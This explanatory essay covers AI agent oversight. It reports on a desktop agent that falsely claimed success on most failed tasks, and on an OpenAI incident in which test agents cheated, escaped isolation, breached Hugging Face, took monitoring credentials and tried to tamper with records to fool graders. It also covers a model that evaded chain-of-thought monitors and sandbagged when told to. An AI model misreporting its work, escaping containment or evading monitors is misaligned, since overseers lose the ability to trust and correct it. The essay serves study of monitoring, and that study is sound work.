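An agent's own report of how the work went can be unreliable, though asking for it would take much less effort than reviewing the record. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent averaged 82.9 on 361 tasks, compared with 72.4 for people. It failed to complete 71 tasks, and it claimed success on 64 of those 71. In the other seven, it ran out of steps or an outside filter stopped it. It had an explicit option to declare failure but never used it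 in about 9,100 calls.

Kumar and colleagues found no sign that the agent was strategically deceiving anyone. A much weaker agent made the same kind of false claim, and its reports of success were right less than half the time, compared with 81% for the stronger agent. Better agents' reports may therefore earn more trust without the agents becoming any more willing to admit failure.

The agent was more candid in its running notes than in its final reports. During one task that it later declared finished, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Remarks like this appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, but failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which left more room for them.

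Kumar and colleagues built an alarm from such remarks and other signs, including how much the agent wrote and how the screen changed. It doesn't use a language model to judge the work. It caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. At these rates about three alarms in five would be correct, because this agent fails often. (Serious misconduct is much rarer, so most alarms for it would be false.)

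In a direct comparison, the alarm caught 41% of failures, while a simpler alarm based on length caught 34%. When a stronger model took over planning after an alarm, the number of fully completed tasks rose from 290 to 305.

### Three weeks of warnings

A monitor's flag helps only if somebody acts on it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents looked for ways to cheat, escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signals.

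| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report gives none |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the hacking test, and on-call responders advised that stopping wasn't required |
| 5 July | Investigators of an outage found that the agents' activity had compromised an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some flaws, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
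| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore identified its agents a week after the attack ended and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the same delay. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

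OpenAI had models reading its agents' reasoning, but mainly for internal coding and not for research workloads like the one in this incident. In Codex, its coding product, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later ran that reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. So part of the failure was that nobody had given a capable monitor access to the right records. Nothing in OpenAI's account attributes the delay to monitors that were too weak to understand the agents.

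The other failures were in how people handled the alerts they had. The responders on 27 June connected the scanning to the test and the message board, and they could have recommended stopping it. The leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet understand what the message board meant. These were failures of human understanding, so a monitor with a higher hit rate might only have sent the same people more alerts.

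OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work, whereas in June the tests continued unless someone saw a reason to stop them. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

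OpenAI replayed the July records through its new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it designed the system.

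A case in September is better evidence. A model in training got onto the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. But this is only one case, and incidents the system missed may not have come to light.

The July agents also obtained hundreds of stored secrets inside OpenAI, and according to Axios these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A capable agent may therefore be able to reach the system that monitors it. The agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated graders, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

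### Reading the agent's reasoning

The investigation relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a problem before it answers or acts. OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during training. The models wrote explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders. Three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), also spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, which they report on in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

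A monitor needs much less skill when it can read an agent's candid reasoning, because it doesn't have to infer what the agent was trying to do. In March 2026, the outlook for this method was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning contains will find it hard to leave anything out.

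Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on certain sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

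OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

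That last figure is hard to interpret alongside the others, because a model that reveals less to the monitor will also be flagged less often. Other OpenAI tests suggest better behaviour, so the improvement may well be real.

Part of the explanation may be Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that the model does some of its reasoning in a form that isn't natural language, so nobody can simply read it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the original news story about this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

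Later research suggests the decline will continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

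OpenAI says both measures are indirect. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning may still write it down. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at getting past monitors.

Developers can sometimes choose a model that is easier to monitor. According to the magazine, OpenAI had earlier found that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to do the same work, so a company that handles millions of requests may find it slower and more expensive.
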